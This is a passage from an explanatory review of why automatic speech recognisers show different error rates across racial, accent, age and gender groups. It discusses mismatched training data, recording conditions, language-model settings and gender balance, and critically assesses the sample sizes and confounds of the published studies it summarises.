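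When only the top two layers were removed, WER for Black speakers rose to 28.1%, the only significant increase for any ethnic group, while overall WER fell slightly. The gap between Black and Asian speakers grew to 15.0 points in absolute terms and about 115% in relative terms. The same kind of damage can therefore affect groups differently when it is mild and look more like a doubling of every group's error rate when it is severe, so testing at a single level of mismatch may mislead.

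### Bias, variance and noise

Better-matched data can remove only some of a group's errors. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's average error into noise, bias and variance:

$$\text{error}_g = N_g + B_g + V_g$$

To illustrate the terms, suppose 100 recognisers are each trained on a different random sample of speech from the same source, then all tested on one recording of the word "kitchen".

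- **Noise** ($N_g$) is the error that even the best possible system would make. If a passing lorry drowned out half the word, no system could be sure that it wasn't "chicken".
- **Bias** ($B_g$) is the error of the majority answer compared with the best possible answer. If the recording is clear and 90 of the 100 recognisers output "chicken", the problem is bias. The term is statistical and has nothing to do with prejudice.
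- **Variance** ($V_g$) comes from disagreement with the majority. If 60 recognisers output "kitchen" and the other 40 output assorted other words, the majority is right but a developer who trains only one recogniser has a 40% chance of getting a bad answer.

The absolute gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in these terms, and those differences can partly cancel. Chen and colleagues proved this for squared error and for predictions scored as right or wrong. WER is a different kind of measure, so the decomposition can guide reasoning about gaps in speech recognition but can't be used to calculate them.

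It also assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, which rules out mismatch. A small extension brings it in. Let $h_S$ be the model that unlimited training data of the existing kind would produce, and $h_g$ the best model of the same design for group $g$. With unlimited data there is no variance, and the error $E_g$ on the group's speech is

$$E_g(h_S) = \underbrace{N_g}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{E_g(h_g) - N_g}_{\text{limits of the design}} + \underbrace{E_g(h_S) - E_g(h_g)}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

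The last two terms are both forms of bias. Training on enough data like the group's own speech replaces $h_S$ with $h_g$ and removes the mismatch term. More data of the existing kind would not change that term. Overcoming the limits of the design requires a more flexible model.

Variance arises because training sets are finite, and it shrinks as the group contributes more speech. Training only on matched data can increase variance if there is too little of it. A recogniser trained on ten hours of perfectly matched speech, instead of 10,000 hours of other speech, would have no mismatch but high variance. Fine-tuning is meant to avoid this by starting from a model trained on the larger dataset.

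Changing the training data doesn't reduce noise. Reducing it takes more information about what the person said, which could come from a better microphone or a video of the speaker's lips. Part of the webcam's disadvantage in Huang and colleagues' experiment may have been noise, since the error on webcam recordings was still twice the error on studio microphone recordings after training on webcam recordings.

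Chen and colleagues estimate the benefit of more data by fitting a learning curve to each group's error. The curve falls towards a floor made up of noise and any remaining bias. Suppose that with $n$ hours of a group's speech its WER, in percentage points, is $c + 200/\sqrt{n}$, where the floor $c$ is 4 for group A and 8 for group B. With 10,000 hours from A and 400 from B, the WERs are 6% and 18%. Increasing B's data to 10,000 hours lowers its WER to 10%, which cuts the absolute gap from 12 points to 4 and the relative gap from 200% to 67%. If the developer then adds more speech from both groups in equal amounts, the absolute gap stays at 4 points and the relative gap rises towards 100%.

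Their own experiments, none of which used speech, suggest that both situations occur. For a model that predicted income from census data, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between men and women in one type of error by 40%. According to the fitted curves, about 4 percentage points of that gap would remain even with unlimited data. For a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, accuracy was highest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, while white patients made up 71%. A group's share of the training data is therefore a poor guide to its error when some groups' outcomes are harder to predict than others'.

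Measuring noise in speech would require knowing how well the best possible recogniser could perform. Comparing two models on the same recordings avoids this problem because the noise is the same for both and cancels out. An experiment that changes the training data but keeps the test recordings fixed can therefore show how much of a gap comes from bias and variance that the new data can remove.

### Sounds or wording

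A speaker group can differ greatly from the training data in pronunciation, which mainly affects the encoder, or in wording, which mainly affects the decoder. A decoder trained on audiobooks, for instance, may do badly on conversation. Koenecke and colleagues tried to separate the two causes when they tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. All five had a large racial gap on the matched interview excerpts. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had a WER of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's, the least accurate, had 45% and 23%.

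They first checked vocabulary, since a recogniser can't output a word it doesn't contain. For each system, they listed every word it had produced for any speaker. The lists covered 98% to 99% of the words that speakers of either race had said. The Black speakers' wording had lower perplexity under GPT-2 and two other language models. One likely reason is that the Black speakers used fewer different words (5,651 against 6,280).

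The test on identical wording used 206 matched phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", spoken by people of the same gender and similar age:

| System | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% | 133% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% | 110% |
| Google | 17% | 11% | 55% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% | 125% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% | 86% |

Since the words were the same, Koenecke and colleagues attribute the gap to pronunciation and prosody (rhythm, pitch and stress). They suggest that the companies had trained on too few recordings of Black speakers. This is plausible, but they did not examine the companies' training data.

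A linguist also counted features of African American English in 150 excerpts. In Rochester, New York, where the features were rarest (0.047 per word), the median WER was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. It was 31% in Washington, DC (0.088 per word) and 38% in Princeville, North Carolina (0.19 per word). This pattern fits the explanation that errors increase as speech differs more from the training data. However, recording conditions may have contributed, because the Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette tape in 2004 and the others digitally about a decade later. Region is another possible factor, because all the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States.

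Average perplexity may understate the role of grammar. The coded excerpts contained an average of 3.5 pronunciation features and only 0.5 grammatical ones, and a rare feature hardly affects an average even if it causes many errors when it occurs. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) measured one feature of each kind in 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers from CORAAL. The pronunciation feature was the loss of a final consonant, as in "tes'" for "test", and the grammatical feature was the omission of "is" or "are", as in "she happy".

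Across five recognisers, the missing verb raised an utterance's word error rate (WER) more than the dropped consonant did. The dropped consonant mostly affected the word that contained it, and its effect on the whole utterance was significant in only one model. When the features occurred together, their effects added up without amplifying each other, though Mojarad and Tang could not rule out a moderate interaction. Larger or better-trained versions of a model had a lower WER overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

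Wording may matter more now that many recognisers use a large language model as the decoder. Mojarad and Tang cite an estimate by Deas and colleagues that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in open text collections for training language models. They also summarise Metzger and colleagues' comparison of 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025, in which the gap between mainstream US English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking.

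### A vowel shift as a systematic mismatch

Many speakers in the American South have vowels that have moved in a regular pattern, which linguists call the Southern Vowel Shift. *Advances in Completely Automated Vowel Analysis for Sociophonetics* (Coto-Solano, Stanford and Reddy, 2021) describes how the vowels of "face" and "dress" in effect switch places, so a Southern "red" can resemble "raid" in another accent. A recogniser trained on other accents would probably make the same mistakes repeatedly, which is bias in the statistical sense.

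Lai, van Hell and Lipski (2025), in *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, looked for such mistakes in recordings of people from eastern Tennessee and central Pennsylvania reading the same two texts. They transcribed the recordings with DARLA, an automatic tool for linguists, and checked which vowels it had confused. The vowel error rate was higher for the Tennessee speakers, and they attribute 50.2% of that group's errors to the Southern Vowel Shift.

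About half of the errors therefore have a specific cause that training on Southern speech might remove. The figure may not apply to current systems, because DARLA's recogniser, at least in 2021, was of a type that predates neural networks and made many errors for all speakers. *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition* (2022) reports DARLA's WER in the Appalachian region as 59.5% for Southern speech and 47.2% for Midland speech, a relative gap of 26%. Measures of speech rhythm did not predict the errors.

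Other evidence on vowels is mixed. When Coto-Solano and colleagues tested DARLA's recogniser and a newer neural one on informal speech from 352 North American speakers, character error rates did not differ significantly by region. But in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues studied four commercial recognisers and found that differences in vowel quality, such as whether speakers pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike, were associated with differences in error between four ethnic groups in the Pacific Northwest. Mojarad and Tang also cite work by Feng and colleagues on Dutch and Mandarin, in which differences in pronunciation explained only a fraction of the gaps between groups.

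### Displaced or scattered sounds

A recogniser can learn the new position of a group's vowels if they are consistently shifted, but relearning the boundaries between sounds will not help much if the encoder represents the group's sounds inconsistently. Herron, Rossato and colleagues compared these possibilities in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition* (2026), using voice commands from 951 speakers in the Sonos corpus.

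They studied five encoders with self-supervised pretraining, which they fine-tuned on Common Voice, and the encoder of a medium-sized Whisper model. An automatic aligner marked where each phoneme (a distinct speech sound, such as the "k" in "kitchen") began and ended. For each speaker, they took 30 examples of each of 25 common phonemes and recorded each encoder's vector for every example at every layer.

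They then trained linear probes on these vectors. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the phoneme from the vector while the encoder stays fixed. They trained some probes on a single group, such as children, and others on a balanced set of groups with the same total number of speakers, and tested them all on new speakers. If children's phonemes are displaced from adults' phonemes, a probe trained only on children should place its boundaries better for them. If children's phonemes are scattered around the same centres as adults', that probe should have no such advantage.

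With balanced training, the best layer of each encoder had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy, with a maximum of 1) between 0.84 and 0.91. Scores were higher for adults than for children, for native speakers of American English than for speakers with Latino or Asian accents, and for white speakers than for African American speakers. The gaps between the best and worst groups were about 3% to 4% for age, 4% to 8% for accent and 2% to 3% for ethnicity. Scores for men and women were about the same.

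Training on one group seldom changed this order. In the later layers, where phonemes were easiest to identify, the same groups did best whichever group the probe had learned from. For most groups the balanced set was at least as good as their own speech. The details varied:

- Probes trained only on children did not help anyone, including children, while probes trained only on adults helped adults at most layers.
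- Each accent group gained a little from its own probes, mostly in the early layers, and the gain was not significant for every encoder.
- African American speakers gained nothing from their own probes, and white speakers gained very little.
- Some individual phonemes improved with own-group training even where the average did not, so a few sounds do seem to be displaced.

The researchers measured scatter directly by computing how far each example of a phoneme lay from the three most similar examples by the same speaker. They chose this over distance from the average because a phoneme's vectors can form several tight clusters, for instance when its sound depends on neighbouring phonemes, and the average may fall between them. The distances were larger for children than for adults, for African American than for white speakers, and, by the final layers, for non-native than for native speakers.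 Phonemes with more scatter were also harder to identify in every encoder and for every attribute.

Herron, Rossato and colleagues conclude that both kinds of error exist and that scatter is probably the greater obstacle. This would help explain why they saw almost no change in either kind of error when they trained an encoder to discard information about the speaker's identity.

The result is evidence against a simple version of the mismatch explanation, in which a recogniser represents everyone's speech well and only needs new boundaries for some groups. A mismatch earlier in training could still explain the gaps, because the probes matched only the final classifier to the group. If an encoder learned mostly from adults, its vectors for children may be scattered as a result, and retraining it on children's speech could make them more consistent. The researchers cite earlier work in which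 encoders pretrained on languages other than English had the same gaps, and they take this as a sign that some speakers are inherently harder to represent. The same gaps would also be expected if the recordings in those languages came mostly from adults.

Some of the measured scatter may be systematic, because the aligner used a standard American pronunciation dictionary. If a speaker says "tes'" for "test", the aligner may still mark a final "t", and the vector for that "t" will represent some other sound. A regular feature of the dialect would then look like random error. Herron, Rossato and colleagues acknowledge that the aligner may make more mistakes for some groups, and they do not know how much of the scatter comes from this.

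A linear probe that identifies one phoneme at a time is also far simpler than a real decoder, which might learn to correct a displaced vowel or use the surrounding words to recover an unclear one. The probes don't measure differences in wording. The null result for African American speakers is weak because only 98 people in the corpus had an ethnicity label. Since the Sonos recordings are clean and of similar quality for everyone, the experiment could not test whether noise, echo or a cheap microphone scatters some groups' sounds more than others'.

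## Do unfamiliar recording conditions widen the gaps?

Before fine-tuning any recogniser on Casual Conversations, Liu and colleagues tested four existing ones on the complete corpus. One was trained on audiobooks and three on social media videos, which are much more like the test recordings. The audiobook model had the widest gaps between speaker groups in percentage points, as expected if unfamiliar recording conditions widen them, but its relative gap between men and women was the smallest of the four.

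### Audiobook and video models on the same speakers

Casual Conversations consists of more than 45,000 videos of about a minute each, in which an interviewer asks a participant everyday questions. The labels describe only the participant, so Liu and colleagues cut out everyone else's speech, which left 573 of the 846 hours. Annotators labeled skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest).

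Skin tone doesn't change the sound of a voice. Liu and colleagues used it because the labels already existed and they expected it to correlate with characteristics that do affect recognition. They don't name any, but dialect, first language and recording quality are plausible candidates. A gap between skin types suggests that some such factor is affecting recognition, but doesn't show which one.

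The four models were:

- an audiobook model, trained on LibriSpeech, with a WER of 2.4% on that corpus's clean test set;
- a video model trained on 14,000 hours of social media video with human transcripts;
- a video model trained on over two million hours, most of them transcribed by larger recognisers;
- the last and largest of those recognisers, called the teacher, which has a billion parameters and had the same two million hours of training data.

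| Model | Overall WER | Gender gap (points) | Gender gap (relative) | Skin-type gap (points) | Skin-type gap (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobook | 34.3% | 5.3 | 16% | 10.0 | 37% |
| Video, 14,000 hours | 13.9% | 4.4 | 37% | 3.8 | 34% |
| Video, over 2 million hours | 9.8% | 2.8 | 32% | 2.6 | 33% |
| Video, teacher | 8.6% | 2.4 | 33% | 2.1 | 30% |

The absolute gaps for skin type and gender both shrink from each row to the next. The skin-type gap falls from 10.0 points to 2.1, but the relative gap falls only from 37% to 30%. The relative gender gap doubles between the audiobook model and the first video model. Men had the higher WER throughout, and the audiobook model's WER was 19.9 points above the first video model's for women and 20.8 points above it for men. The mismatch therefore added about 20 points for both men and women, which explains why the audiobook model's relative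 gender gap is small.

Age followed a different pattern. The audiobook model had a WER of 36.1% for participants aged 18 to 30 and 30.9% for those over 45, a relative gap of 17%. For each video model, the WERs of the three age groups were within 0.2 points of one another. Here the mismatch does seem to have hurt younger speakers more. Perhaps older participants talk more like people reading a book aloud. Liu and colleagues don't explain the gap or report a significance test for age.

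The skin-type result depends heavily on one small group. Type I speakers had the lowest WER with every model, but they supplied only 22 of the 573 hours. All four models transcribed the same people, so if those few speakers were easy to recognise, their advantage would appear in every row of the table. The type with the highest WER also changed, from V for the first two models to III for the other two. Without type I, the relative gap between the best and worst of the remaining five types shrank as the training data improved, from 21% for the audiobook model to 15%, 12% and 8% for the three video models.

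Significance tests show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues bootstrapped the difference between every pair of skin types and found the largest number of significant differences for the audiobook model and the smallest for the video models. The gender gap was significant for all four models.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the variety of the videos helped to even out the error rates. It may have, but the audiobook and video models differ in too many other ways to be sure. The video models were trained on at least 14 times as much speech. The audiobook model's encoder uses the complete recording, while the first two video models transcribe speech as it arrives. The videos also contain a wider range of speakers as well as of rooms and microphones, so even models matched in encoder design and amount of training data would not separate the effect of recording conditions from that of speaker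 population. The last two rows of the table compare models trained on the same data. The teacher was more accurate than the smaller model, but Liu and colleagues did not find its errors more evenly distributed.

### Reading, speeches and conversation

A second test from the same year, *ASR4REAL* (Riviere, Copet and Synnaeve, 2021), varied the speaking style by running ten recognisers on accented reading, rehearsed speeches and conversation. These systems are now several generations old, but the comparison is still useful because six of them were trained only on audiobooks. The table compares one of these six, a large wav2vec 2.0 model, with the largest version of RASR, a recogniser trained on 4,500 hours of more varied speech. Each figure is the median WER across a group's speakers.

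| Test | Groups compared | Audiobook-trained wav2vec 2.0 | RASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native and non-native speakers reading the same text | Best and worst accent | 4.8% and 13.7% | 4.2% and 13.2% |
| Indian speakers reading English | Best and worst accent | 10.9% and 19.6% | 11.1% and 18.8% |
| Speeches in the European Parliament | Best and worst accent | 14.7% and 24.0% | 12.3% and 21.9% |
| CORAAL interviews | Upper and lower working class | 37.8% and 96.3% | 25.2% and 43.9% |

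The two models had almost the same accent gaps on reading and speeches, between 8 and 10 points. They diverged only on the interviews, where the gap was 58.5 points (155% in relative terms) for the audiobook-trained model and 18.7 points (74%) for RASR.

The contrast is less clear across all ten systems than in this pair. All ten had a higher WER for lower working-class speakers, but three other audiobook-trained systems had relative gaps of only 53% to 78%, much like RASR's. The smallest RASR model, trained on the same amount of speech as the largest, had the widest relative gap, at 290%, with WERs of 29.5% and 115%. In percentage points, the six audiobook-trained systems had class gaps of 28 to 64, while three of the other four had gaps of 12 to 21. Mismatch therefore predicts the absolute gap better than the relative one, as it did with Casual Conversations.

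Riviere and colleagues don't report how many speakers are in each class they compare. The *CORAAL User Guide* (Kendall and Farrington, 2018) applies the labels "lower working class" and "upper working class" to interviews that linguists taped in Washington, DC, in 1968 and 1969. Its table adds up to 20 speakers in the lower group and 21 in the upper. The corpus also includes Washington interviews from 2015 to 2017, but these have different class labels. ORAAL, the project that publishes the corpus, describes those labels as a way to orient users, without a basis in social theory.

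If the comparison rests on the older interviews, 20 speakers per class is probably enough to show that the audiobook-trained model had a gap. The model's published median and 90th percentile on CORAAL imply a standard deviation between speakers of roughly 39 points. With that, the sample-size formula from Herron and colleagues gives a detectable gap of about 35 points, well below 58.5 points. The size of the gap is much less certain. The published 90th percentile on CORAAL is infinite for three of the ten systems, so something probably went wrong in processing some of the recordings.

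The two classes were similar in age, since 13 speakers in each were under 19. The fieldworkers also used a reel-to-reel recorder for both classes, so tape itself doesn't explain the gap. But they recorded in various places, including an office, a church and participants' homes, and the rooms may have differed by class.

### A language model from the wrong domain

Some of the error on CORAAL came from the text used to train the language model. Riviere and colleagues tested another wav2vec 2.0 model, pretrained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks, in three ways: without a separate language model, with one trained on LibriSpeech text at the recommended settings, and with the same language model at the best settings they could find. The settings include the language model's weight, $\alpha$.

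| Test | No language model | Recommended settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native and non-native speakers reading the same text | 7.2% | 7.3% | 6.7% |
| Speeches in the European Parliament | 18.3% | 18.9% | 18.3% |
| Conversations in the Buckeye corpus | 32.6% | 34.6% | 31.0% |
| CORAAL interviews | 55.6% | 109% | 52.2% |

At the recommended settings, the audiobook language model nearly doubled the median WER on CORAAL and raised it by two points on Buckeye. Both corpora are conversational, so conversational style can't fully explain the difference. A likely explanation is that the language model has the most influence when the encoder's output is ambiguous. Old tapes and an unfamiliar dialect would make it ambiguous more often, and the decoder would then replace what people said with wording typical of books.

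With better settings, the language model no longer did damage, but it was only slightly better than using none. That small benefit is a best case, because Riviere and colleagues deliberately searched for the settings on the test data to find out whether any good ones existed.

Training the language model on more varied text reduced errors on read speech but increased them on conversation. For the large RASR model, a language model trained on web pages cut the WER on the shared reading text from 8.3% to 6.5% at the recommended settings, but raised it from 24.9% to 27.4% on Buckeye and from 33.5% to 36.7% on CORAAL.

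The test also casts doubt on the class gaps. When Riviere and colleagues compared the classes, all four wav2vec 2.0 systems used the audiobook language model at its recommended settings. The model in the table above had a WER of 40.3% for the upper working class and 104% for the lower. Without the language model, its median WER for the whole corpus was only 55.6%, so the lower group's WER would probably have been far below 104%, though Riviere and colleagues don't publish class figures for that condition. A single setting tuned for audiobooks may therefore have caused a good part of the apparent difference in how well the recogniser handles the two groups' voices.

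### Do the gaps only reflect worse microphones?

In CORAAL they might, because its interviewers used different equipment in different places.

Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, compared a large Whisper model's WER across places in the corpus. The WER was 56% on interviews from Princeville, North Carolina, recorded on cassette, and between 25% and 27% on two sets of digital recordings from Georgia. They then tested Whisper on 316 utterances from a documentary in which Princeville residents talk about everyday life in similar interviews, recorded with professional equipment. The WER was 29.3%.

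If the people in the film speak as the people on the cassettes do, equipment accounts for most of Princeville's extra error. That assumption is hard to check, because people may speak more carefully for a film crew and an editor has reason to keep the clearest passages. Li and colleagues call for further work on speaking style. The language of the interviews also differs. When they trained a small language model on the transcripts from each place, every model trained on another place's transcripts had its highest perplexity on Princeville's. Dialect and recording equipment therefore vary together in CORAAL, which they call confounding by provenance, and any comparison that includes the Princeville interviews probably overstates the effect of dialect.

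The two should be easier to separate in Fair-Speech, because its recordings are more alike. Herron and colleagues measured the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the power of the speech relative to that of the background noise. They discarded recordings below 10 decibels, the level at which the speech has ten times the power of the noise, but most recordings met this threshold.

The most direct check on noise comes from Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*. They estimated the signal-to-noise ratio of every Fair-Speech utterance, fitted a straight line predicting WER from that ratio, and tested whether ethnicity explained the remaining differences in WER. It did in all 34 settings, which were Whisper models of different sizes with and without compression. Adjusting for noise also increased the ratio of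 the worst group's WER to the best group's in every setting, by 15% on average. For the largest Whisper model, the unadjusted WERs were 9.8% for Black speakers and 3.3% for Asian speakers, a ratio of 2.99. A 15% increase would raise that ratio to 3.44.

The analysis supports the claim that background noise doesn't explain the ethnicity gap in Fair-Speech, but it doesn't establish that the worst-served group had cleaner recordings. Cleaner recordings could be why the WER ratio increased after adjusting for noise, but the increase could also be partly arithmetic. If the adjustment lowered both groups' WERs by half a percentage point, the ratio would rise from 2.99 to 3.35 while the absolute gap stayed the same.

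The result is also less certain than "34 out of 34" suggests. All 34 settings used the same recordings and one family of models, so they are close to repeats of a single test. The statistical test compares individual utterances, about 45 from each of 593 speakers, without accounting for the speaker, so it is prone to false positives.

Signal-to-noise ratio also misses some recording problems. A quiet bathroom can still echo, and a cheap microphone can distort a loud voice without adding hiss. Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that their control doesn't capture reverberation or this kind of distortion. They did not run a broader measure of perceived sound quality, so the recordings could still differ between groups in ways that affect recognition.

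### Spoiling the recordings on purpose

Another approach is to degrade the recordings while keeping the speakers and their words the same. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala and colleagues did this with nine recognisers on Fair-Speech and Common Voice. They added background noise, added echo, inserted silence, or blanked out parts of the audio, each at three levels of severity.

Severely damaging the audio usually narrowed the relative gaps between ethnic groups in Fair-Speech. Blanking out 30% of the audio lowered the ratio of worst to best WER for all nine models. Adding noise as loud as the speech lowered it for most of them, by 3% to 41%. One exception was the larger of two Granite models, whose relative gap rose from 128% to about 155%. A strong echo raised the ratio for four models, by 9% to 13%.

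Accent gaps in Common Voice sometimes widened a great deal:

- The larger Qwen3-ASR model had the smallest relative accent gap on clean audio, 82%. With moderate noise (10 decibels) the gap rose to 196%. WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian ones. Noise shouldn't make anyone easier to recognise, so part of this increase is probably chance.
- For a small Whisper model, inserting silence equal to a quarter of the recording's length raised the relative gap from 223% to 1,400%. The WER for African accents roughly quadrupled, which Ginjala and colleagues attribute to loops in which the decoder produces text that nobody said. With more silence the gap fell back almost to its original size.

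The second result comes from a small group. The test set in the next release of Common Voice had only 53 clips labelled as African-accented, and with so few, a handful of runaway transcripts can greatly change a group's WER. Still, the two cases show that a model with fairly even error rates across groups on clean recordings can have quite uneven ones when the recordings are slightly worse.

These experiments don't isolate mismatch either, because blanking and loud noise also cause errors that no training data could prevent. They also degrade every group's audio in the same way, whereas people's phones and homes differ. Lin and colleagues report that noise harms recognition more for some groups than for others, but that there are hardly any systematic audits across device types.

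### Black and white patients with the same microphones

In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) recorded ordinary home nursing visits in New York, using identical wireless clip-on microphones for patients and nurses and a separate channel for each person. They chose ten long recordings with little background noise, five from the 16 Black patients and five from the 19 white patients, and transcribed all 860 patient utterances in them by hand.

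| System | Median WER, Black patients | Median WER, white patients | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general | 50% | 33% | 52% |
| Amazon, medical | 54% | 37% | 46% |
| Whisper | 75% | 72% | 4% |

Both Amazon gaps were statistically significant, and the Whisper gap was not. Poor equipment is an unlikely cause of the Amazon gaps, since the microphones were the same and the homes were fairly quiet. Whisper's gap was small, but it got most words wrong for both groups.

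The medical version was worse than the general one for both groups, although these were conversations about health. Zolnoori and colleagues attribute this to its training on clinicians' language, which differs from patients' colloquial speech. It was better at recognising the names of medicines and other medical terms, missing about half of the 21 that were used, while the general version missed nearly two thirds. Training data can therefore cover the subject of a conversation but poorly represent the speakers.

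Part of the error came from misidentifying the speaker rather than misrecognising words. In quick exchanges, the systems sometimes attributed a patient's words to the nurse. This affected short utterances most. The general Amazon system averaged a WER of 86% on utterances under five words and 37% on those over eleven. These errors probably don't explain the racial gap, because both groups averaged about 13 words per utterance.

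Zolnoori and colleagues think the gap probably stems from training data with too few Black speakers. They did not test this, and ten patients are too few to establish the gap itself. Their significance test compared utterances without accounting for each patient having contributed dozens of them. With five speakers per group and a standard deviation of 15 points between speakers, the formula from Herron and colleagues gives a smallest detectable gap of about 27 points, which is larger than the Amazon gaps of 17 points.

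## Does a larger or more varied set of training speakers remove the gaps?

Koenecke et al. and Zolnoori et al. suspect that recognisers make more errors for Black speakers because the training data includes too few of them. Changing who is in the training set tests this kind of explanation directly. Researchers have tried this with gender, the only attribute that LibriSpeech records for its readers.

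### The share of women in the training data

Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2019), in *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance*, trained a recogniser on about 100 hours of French radio and television, all of it prepared speech such as news. Women were 33% of the speakers but did only 23% of the talking. On another 70 hours of broadcasts, which included debates and entertainment shows, the average WER was 42.9% for women and 34.3% for men, a relative gap of 25%. The gap was confined to some kinds of speech:

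| Test speech | Median WER, women | Median WER, men | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 25% | Yes |
| Prepared | 18% | 21% | No |
| Spontaneous | 61% | 37% | Yes |
| Anchors | 21% | 21% | No |
| Occasional speakers | 39% | 29% | Yes |

Anchors here are people who account for more than 1% of both the turns and the speaking time in a show, and occasional speakers account for less than 1% of each. The significance threshold was p < 0.001. At the usual 5% threshold, women's lower WER on prepared speech would also be significant.

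The gender gap appeared where the speaking style was unfamiliar but not in prepared speech, so women's small share of the training data doesn't seem enough to cause it without an interaction with style. Garnerin and colleagues note that their recogniser adjusts itself to each speaker. They suggest that this adjustment makes up for having few women in the training data when the speech is otherwise familiar, but not when the style also differs or the speaker says very little. Repeating the test without the adjustment would check this. The choice of guests and topics may also matter, since women had the higher WER on some shows and men on others.

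The experiment used only one training set, so it could not show that a different share of women would have changed the result. The same team varied the share in *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data* (2021), using three LibriSpeech training sets that differed only in the proportion of speech from each gender. Women reportedly had the higher WER even when they supplied 70% of the training speech. The team concluded that the recogniser was largely robust to gender balance but sensitive to how well the individual training speakers matched the test speakers.

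ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, varied the gender balance of the training data in finer steps. They fine-tuned eleven copies of a small Whisper model on 2,671 LibriSpeech chapters each, raising the share read by women from 0% for the first copy to 100% for the last. They tested every copy on the 33 speakers of the harder LibriSpeech test set.

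| Chapters read by women | WER, women | WER, men | Men's WER minus women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 11.69% | 9.07% | −2.62 points |
| 0% | 8.48% | 8.42% | −0.06 |
| 10% | 8.15% | 9.62% | 1.47 |
| 20% | 8.02% | 8.48% | 0.46 |
| 30% | 9.20% | 9.99% | 0.79 |
| 40% | 9.11% | 8.33% | −0.78 |
| 50% | 8.50% | 8.94% | 0.44 |
| 60% | 9.07% | 9.16% | 0.09 |
| 70% | 7.49% | 7.68% | 0.19 |
| 80% | 9.59% | 10.23% | 0.64 |
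| 90% | 9.33% | 10.59% | 1.26 |
| 100% | 7.62% | 9.51% | 1.89 |

ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that a 60% to 70% share of women in the training data gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness, and that adding women generally helps women. But the differences between their models look more like noise. Across the eleven fine-tuned models, the correlation between the share of women and women's WER is only 0.07. Overall WER falls from 9.1% to 7.6% and rises again to 9.9% as the share goes from 60% to 70% to 80%, and it is hard to see why such similar mixtures should produce such different recognisers. They report no repeat runs with different random choices, which would show how much WER varies by chance. Liu, Veliche and Peng also used this test set, and could not establish a gender gap on it even when men's WER was 1.28 times women's.

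The men-only row is more informative. Before fine-tuning, women's WER was 29% higher than men's. Fine-tuning on men alone cut women's WER by more than three percentage points and brought it level with men's. The model could therefore learn what it lacked from male readers, perhaps the sound of audiobook recordings or the style of LibriSpeech transcripts.

ElGhazaly and colleagues also looked for causes other than gender. The training sets hardly differed in the reading difficulty of their chapters or in how close the chapters were in meaning to the test chapters, so neither can explain the differences in WER. The researchers think a wide range of pitch in the training voices helps. But the range of pitch changed along with the share of women, so the experiment can't separate the two, and the men-only model, which was trained on the fewest high voices, had the third-lowest overall WER of the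 eleven.

### What a scaling law predicts for a small group

Women are not a rare group in LibriSpeech, and presumably not in the 680,000 hours on which OpenAI had already trained Whisper. Extra speech might help a rare group much more. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for how a group's error depends on its own data and on everyone's data together:

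$$\text{error}_g \approx \frac{a_g}{n_g^{\,p}} + \frac{b_g}{n^{\,q}} + \delta_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from group $g$ and $n$ is the total from all groups. The constants $a_g$ and $b_g$ set how much the group loses from a shortage of its own examples and of examples overall, and the exponents $p$ and $q$ set how quickly the benefit of more data fades. The floor $\delta_g$ has the same meaning as in the learning curves of Chen and colleagues. The middle term is new and accounts for the benefit a group gets from other groups' speech.

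Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to images, text and tabular data, so its application to speech is an extrapolation. Suppose both exponents are ½, $n$ counts hours, and for both of two groups $a$ is 100, $b$ is 200 and the floor is 4% (the numbers are invented). The groups then differ only in how much speech they supply:

| Training data | WER, group A | WER, group B | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
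| 9,800 hours from A, 200 from B | 7.0% | 13.1% | 86% |
| Twice as much from both | 6.1% | 10.4% | 70% |
| Original data plus 200 hours from B | 7.0% | 11.0% | 57% |
| 5,000 hours from each | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |

Doubling the whole collection adds 10,000 hours and lowers B's WER by 2.7 points. Adding 200 hours from B alone lowers it by 2.1 points. Giving the two groups equal shares of the training data raises A's WER by 0.4 points and closes the gap in this example, but only because both groups have the same lowest achievable WER.

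The benefit shrinks quickly for a group that already supplies plenty of speech. With the same constants, raising a group's share of 10,000 hours from 30% to 70% would lower its WER by only 0.6 points. This may partly explain why changing the share of women has had so little effect. It also makes those experiments weak evidence about groups that supply 1% or 2% of the training speech.

In the formula, $n_g$ counts examples, not speakers. A recogniser would probably learn less about a dialect from two hundred hours of speech by five speakers than from two hundred hours by five hundred speakers, but $n_g$ is the same in both cases.

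### Gender gaps in 19 languages

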